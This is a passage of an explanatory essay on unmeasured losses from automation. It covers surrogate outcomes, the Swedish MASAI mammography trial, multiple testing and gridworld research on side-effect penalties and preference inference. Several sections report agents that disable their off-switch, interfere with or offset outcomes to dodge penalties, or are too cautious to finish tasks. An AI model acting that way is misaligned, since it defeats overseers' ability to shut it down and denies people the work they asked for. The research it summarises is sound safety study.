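The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish mathematics experiment produced a similar reversal, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the paradox can also arise when something unmeasured, such as motivation, influences both the early and the late results. Adding more early measures makes it easier to defend using them as a substitute for the late results. The university could add a short unaided quiz, but someone would first have to suspect that practice mattered.

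The method can work well when the early and late outcomes are closely related. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Automation is a harder case because it usually stays in place and keeps affecting people after researchers take their early measurements. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also warn that predictions from an index often have narrow confidence intervals, which don't reflect the chance that an assumption is false.

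### The Swedish mammography trial

The researchers behind MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, waited to measure a later outcome directly. According to Sánchez, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest.

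| Outcome | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI support. Many organisations would have measured only the workload and the number of cancers found. But screening can find more cancers by detecting ones that would never have harmed anyone, while still missing dangerous ones. So the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. If single reading had missed many dangerous cancers, this number should have risen.

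The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for *non-inferiority*, meaning the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. It doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. Each group had about 53,000 women, but only about 82 interval cancers occurred with AI and 93 without it, so a single hospital could not have learned much from an outcome this rare.

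The trial's three published analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel reasonably takes this as a sign of real benefit, but the evidence is indirect.

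These outcomes also don't show whether the radiologists' unaided skill changed, because they had the software's help. As in the colonoscopy trials, a loss of skill could have made AI look better by comparison, if the same radiologists also did the standard readings. To measure any change in skill, the researchers could have asked the radiologists to read a set of old mammograms without AI before the trial, and a comparable set each year afterwards. This would have cost little compared with screening 100,000 women.

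### Outcomes nobody chose

All these methods depend on what somebody decided to measure. An organisation can catch more losses by also measuring outcomes for the people who do the work, those who use its results and those outside the organisation, but each added outcome is another chance of a false alarm. If the organisation tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the machine affects none of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

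The Bonferroni correction, a common one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, the threshold for each is 0.25%. To keep 80% power to detect the fall from 28% to 22%, the hospital would need about 1,550 examinations in each period instead of 813. If it couldn't collect that many, the correction would make it more likely to overlook a real loss.

Hua chose not to correct for multiple tests and checked whether many versions of the analysis gave results in the same direction. Only one of the alternative settings for the Fable 5 comparison gave a significant gain, of 3.6 points, and Hua did not treat it as the main finding. For hidden losses, a good compromise is to name two or three main outcomes in advance, report all the others, and retest any worrying results on new people, so that a false alarm leads only to a second test. Sánchez points out that researchers usually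 make medical trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms, so a trial that finds no significant harm is weak evidence of safety.

Open-ended reports can reveal outcomes that are missing from the list. An organisation can ask staff and customers every few months what has become harder, what they no longer hear about and whom they no longer talk to. It should ask the holdout group the same questions, since people complain about work whether or not it has been automated. Diaries are useful because people write down small difficulties before they forget or get used to them. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) took this approach with knowledge workers who had to do without language models. Such reports suggest what to measure next, but they can't show how common a loss is, and people can't report an effect they haven't noticed.

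Keeping detailed records leaves a chance to look into such effects later, as the London busmen's uniform sizes did.

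## Algorithms that protect what the objective leaves out

An organisation can look for hidden losses before and after it automates an activity. Some alignment researchers have tried to design automated systems that avoid harming things their objectives omit. The main ideas date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers tested them mostly in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares, where a software agent moves around, pushes objects and earns reward for reaching a goal.

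Someone who writes a reward for such an agent has to specify what it should do and everything it should leave alone, and the second list is far longer. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty, the *frame problem* of specifying everything an action does not change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every omitted attribute fixed assumes a solution to this problem. The gridworld researchers were looking for a partial solution that didn't need the full list.

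### Penalties for changing the world

One approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided such a penalty into two parts. The *baseline* is the state of the world that serves as the point of comparison, and the other part measures how far the actual state has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

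*r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the baseline, *d* is the distance between them and β is the weight of the penalty.

Their measure of distance, *relative reachability*, counts the options that the agent has lost. Let *R*(*s*; *x*) be 1 if the agent can still get from *s* to another state *x*, and 0 if it can't. (In a second version, *R* also falls with the number of steps.) If there are |*S*| possible states, the distance is

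*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, five of them with an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes those five unreachable, so *d* is 0.5, and with a β of 10 the penalty is 5. The agent therefore won't break the vase to take a shortcut that gains 1. But if the penalty for breaking some eggs is 5 and the reward for an omelette is 50, the agent will make the omelette. An older method checked only whether the agent could return to its starting point. It gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so if a task required one irreversible action, the agent had no reason to avoid others.

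The choice of baseline can also cause problems. An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state where it exists, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. The researchers call this behaviour *interference*.

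The designer could instead compare the actual world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to take it. But if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt, the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives, because it would have broken without the agent. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

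A *stepwise* baseline removes this incentive by comparing the actual world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. On its own, it misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase hits the ground, doing nothing will no longer save it. Designers therefore simulate both futures some way ahead. Even then, doing nothing may be a poor standard. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

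### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considered goals instead of reachable states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some additional goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

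Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The method calculates a penalty by adding up how much an action changes the value of each additional goal, up or down, compared with doing nothing. It divides the penalty by the sum of the goals' values if the agent does nothing, multiplies the result by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent is, and subtracts that from the reward. Suppose three additional goals would be worth 4, 3 and 3 if the agent did nothing, and 1, 3 and 2 if it broke a vase. The penalty is 4 and the sum is 10. With Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by 0.27 (0.67 × 4/10), so the agent will break it only if doing so earns more than 0.27 in extra reward from the task.

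The additional goals don't have to mention vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that different goals often depend on the same things. Damage to a factory machine, for example, makes it harder to produce anything the machine could make.

Unlike relative reachability, this penalty covers gains as well as losses. If the operators are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would make it more able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Turner and colleagues tested the methods in five gridworlds. Their full method, which had a perfect model of each world, got the best result in all five and did not disable the off-switch. Relative reachability failed in two, disabling the switch in one and returning a rescued vase to the belt in the other. A version of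 their method without a model also disabled the switch.

An agent can also be too cautious to complete its task. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of the additional goals and received a penalty of exactly λ. The reward for completing the task was 1, so an agent with a λ above 1 never finished it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want to use the same place for something else later. Their agent earns additional reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. If it would need *n* steps to complete a task, that task contributes γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. With this reward alone, the agent would again take the sushi, since a future task might involve it. The method therefore adds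 an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start and would need *n*′ steps. In a world without chance events, the task now contributes

γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, *n*′ is infinite and the task contributes nothing, whatever the agent does. If the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, *n* is infinite and the agent loses the value of every task that needs the vase.

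This method avoided side effects and interference in the four gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues could compute it exactly. In a fifth, with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the additional reward. Their proof that the method avoids interference applies only to worlds where nothing happens by chance. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the designer would want the agent to let him do it that time and protect the vase the other nine, which is hard to arrange outside a simulation.

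Krakovna and colleagues had also changed their minds about the baseline. In their new example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no incentive to close it. They therefore returned to comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start. This makes offsetting possible again, but some offsetting is welcome, such as closing the door. To prevent the bad kind, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as a rescued vase stays intact, not just once for the rescue.

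Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that attainable utility preservation, using a single randomly generated goal, also reduced side effects in SafeLife, a game full of living patterns that an agent can easily destroy. SafeLife is much more complex than a room with one vase, but it is still a simulation with fixed rules.

### What an intact vase tells a robot

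Most of these penalties treat changes that people would welcome the same as changes they would hate. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people have already arranged the places where robots will work, so the arrangement is evidence of which changes matter to them. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. She has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

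Their algorithm turns this into a calculation:

1. It describes each state of the room by a list of features *f*(*s*), such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and θ stands for the unknown weights.
2. It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose the actions that brought her more reward. For any θ, this gives a probability for every path τ that she could have taken before the robot arrived.
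3. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the state the robot finds, *s*₀:

 *p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(τ | θ)

4. It searches for the weights that best explain *s*₀, also taking account of which weights were plausible beforehand.
5. It combines Alice's estimated weights with the stated ones, θ_Alice + λθ_stated, and the robot acts on the result.

An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it, as some invented figures show. Suppose she has crossed the room three times, and on each crossing she had a 30% chance of avoiding the vase by luck if she didn't care about it and a 95% chance of avoiding it if she did. The chance of finding it intact is then about 3% (0.3³) if she doesn't care and 86% (0.95³) if she does. Someone who thought both equally likely before seeing the intact vase should now be about 97% sure that she cares. The algorithm produces a set of weights instead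 of a percentage, but it uses the same kind of evidence.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives in gridworlds where the stated objective left something out.

| Simulated world | Stated objective only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the short path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
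| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery nobody mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty for changed features led the robot to break the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery example, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, so the train ran out of power. With the inference algorithm, the robot supplied another battery because one was gone and the train was running. The algorithm also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, which explained the missing one equally well, but the mistake did no harm here.

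The algorithm failed in the last world because Alice had never had a reason to go near the vase. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence either way, and the robot walked through it. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point, the robot avoided the vase, because the algorithm then considered paths that would have taken her past it.

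The result also depends on how long the algorithm assumes Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it can't rule out many goals she might have had. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it may infer that she has little interest in apples because she has picked only two in 100 steps. Shah and colleagues also mention a preference that the method can't detect. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, and it has remained despite what they do.

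The original algorithm needed a perfect model of how the room worked and a list of features written by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with neural networks in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) and used the method to teach simulated robots some movement skills. This removed a large practical obstacle, but the method still relies on people having acted on their preferences.

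### The stated objective as evidence

A robot can also learn from the circumstances in which its designer wrote the objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assumed that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Outside those situations, the reward is a much less reliable guide to what the designers want.

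"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target by crossing dirt and, where possible, avoiding grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. The environment she had in mind has no lava, so a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore can't tell which she meant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write *w*\* for the weights that Alice really wants, *w̃* for the weights she wrote and *M̃* for the environment she had in mind. If *φ*(ξ) describes the features of a path ξ, the probability that she would write *w̃* is

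P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β E[*w*\* · *φ*(ξ)])

The expectation is over the paths that a robot following *w̃* would take in *M̃*. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to paths she really wants, and a larger β means the robot assumes she is more skilled at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each *w*\*, given what she wrote. Because *M̃* contained no lava, the robot learns nothing about lava, and every value for it that was plausible before is still plausible.

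The robot then plans for the worst plausible case. If the value of a square of lava could be anything from −10 to +10, the robot plans as if it were −10 and walks around the square. In tests where lava covered 5% of the ground, this method kept the robot out of lava much more reliably than following the stated reward. The method also worked when the robot saw only raw measurements of the ground and had no category for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The inference was harder in that case because the robot had to find a reward that matched the resulting behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

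The same caution would keep the robot away from a large pot of gold that Alice hadn't thought of. The method also assumes that her reward was right for the environment she had in mind, so it wouldn't correct a mistake in how she scored grass. It also isn't obvious how a robot should be cautious. *Inverse Reward Design* shows that a choice based on the worst case can change if someone merely moves the zero point of a feature, so the robot needs a reference point. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including using the worst case for each state, using the worst case for a whole path, and comparing with a set of reference features.

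Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would do better if it used its uncertainty to decide what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) followed up by asking the designer to compare possible reward functions, chosen to make her answers as informative as possible.

### Asking before changing something

Asking about everything would exhaust the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how an agent could choose a few good questions. The agent may change *free* features of the world, must never change *locked* ones, and doesn't know whether it may change the rest. It treats these *unknown* features as locked until the user says otherwise.

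In one example, an agent has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of them also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The algorithm first finds the best route for each possible set of permissions. A third box and another door aren't part of any of these routes, so the agent never needs to ask about them.

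The agent then chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a better one. Suppose the only route known to be safe is worth 0, the route through the door is worth 4, the route across the carpet is worth 10, and the agent may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been allowed, so it loses 4. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is off limits but the carpet would have been allowed, so it loses 10. It therefore asks about the carpet. Asking only about a box would not help, because moving a box is useful only if the agent may also open the door.

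Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their method always found the question with the smallest maximum regret. A simpler method that added features one at a time did nearly as well when the agent could ask about only a few carpets or almost all of them. Their method's advantage was clearest in between, for example when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh later considered an agent that knows of no safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

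The agent in the 2018 paper knows exactly how its actions affect every feature and lacks only the user's permission. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents whose model leaves out the side effect. For example, an agent may push a box over a rug because its model doesn't include the fact that this dirties the rug. The paper proposes that the agent learn from users' feedback, or that people change the environment so that less can go wrong, for example by rolling up the rug. Feedback can correct a gap in the model only after somebody notices the side effect.

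### Language-model agents

Nobody can list every state of an office computer, so the exact calculations used in gridworlds don't transfer to agents that send emails and edit files. Unlike the gridworld agents, language models have already learned many unwritten norms, but they may not follow a norm that an instruction doesn't mention.

In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan and colleagues tested agents on 144 cases in which the instructions often left out something important for safety. A language model simulated the tools so that mistakes did no real damage. The safest agent, GPT-4 with additional safety instructions, still failed in 23.9% of cases. Another language model labelled the failures, and human reviewers judged that about two-thirds of a sample would have been real failures outside the simulation, so the true rate may be lower.

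Asking for missing information can help these agents too. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from descriptions of real software problems and tested several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had trouble distinguishing complete instructions from incomplete ones, but they solved more problems when a simulated user gave them the missing details. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are poor estimates of how today's agents behave. A current test should still measure separately whether an agent recognises that something is missing and whether it makes good use of the answer.

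*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts one of the older penalties, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the values in the penalty with other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system is running instead of fixing it in advance. The adjustment uses *conformal* methods, statistical techniques that set a threshold from past errors, and gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This addresses the problem of agents that are too cautious to finish their tasks or too careless to be safe. But the system can count an outcome as undesirable only if someone has a way to recognise it.

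### What would protect a by-product

The university's writing assistant is a harder test than the vase because its model of the world might include drafts, deadlines and marks but not the student's practice in reasoning. A penalty on changes to what the model includes would then not cover the practice she loses when the assistant writes her essays.

Adding her skill to the model wouldn't be enough, because relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks all protect what the *agent* can still do. A broken vase limits what both the robot and Alice can do later, so protecting the robot's options also protects hers. But when a student stops learning to reason, the assistant can write next year's essays just as easily, so protecting the assistant's options doesn't protect the student's skill.

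Inference from the state fails for the same reason it missed the distant vase and the oxygen. The hotel doorman would have learned to recognise guests whether or not the hotel cared, so his knowledge isn't evidence of what the hotel wants. The method might still detect a by-product that somebody deliberately maintained. If a lecturer had kept October free every year to meet struggling students, her calendar would be evidence that she valued finding out who they were.

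Inverse reward design offers a more promising way to think about the problem. The hotel wrote the doorman's job description for a world in which a person always stood at the entrance. In that world, the service would have been much the same whether or not the description included recognising guests. A system using inverse reward design would therefore treat the value of recognition as unknown once the person had gone, just as Alice's robot treats the value of lava as unknown. To do so, it would need some representation of recognition. It would also need a better rule than planning for the worst case, because removing a person changes so much that such a rule would prevent almost any automation.

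Questions could replace that rule. The features in Zhang and colleagues' method could be tasks that people now perform, each locked until somebody agrees that people may stop doing it. For the essay assignment, these might include drafting, checking references and marking. The first questions would be about the tasks whose automation would save the most. The lecturer could answer that students should keep drafting without having to put a value on practice in reasoning. But the method would need an accurate account of who does what, and its questions would have to reach people who knew the answers. Like the checklist for customer support, it would miss a benefit that nobody had noticed.

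The future tasks approach could be extended to count what people will be able to do. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) took a step in this direction by rewarding gridworld agents partly for how well others could expect to do afterwards. For the writing assistant, a future task might be "this student answers an unfamiliar question next year without help". The baseline would be a student who had kept writing her own essays.

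The earlier problems with baselines would recur. If the designer compared staff's skills with those on the first day, the system would have a reason to stop a skilled porter from retiring, much as the agent in the restaurant took the sushi. If the penalty covered gains as well as losses, it would discourage a tutor from teaching anything. The designer would have to penalise only losses of human skill and find another way to protect the off-switch.

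The system would also need to predict how practice builds skill over several years, but episodes in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds lasted at most 20 steps. A designer would have little basis for that prediction, because the colonoscopy studies couldn't establish even how much skill experienced doctors lose in a few months. Regularly testing students without the assistant could correct the prediction over time, if the university was willing to change the assistant when results began to fall.
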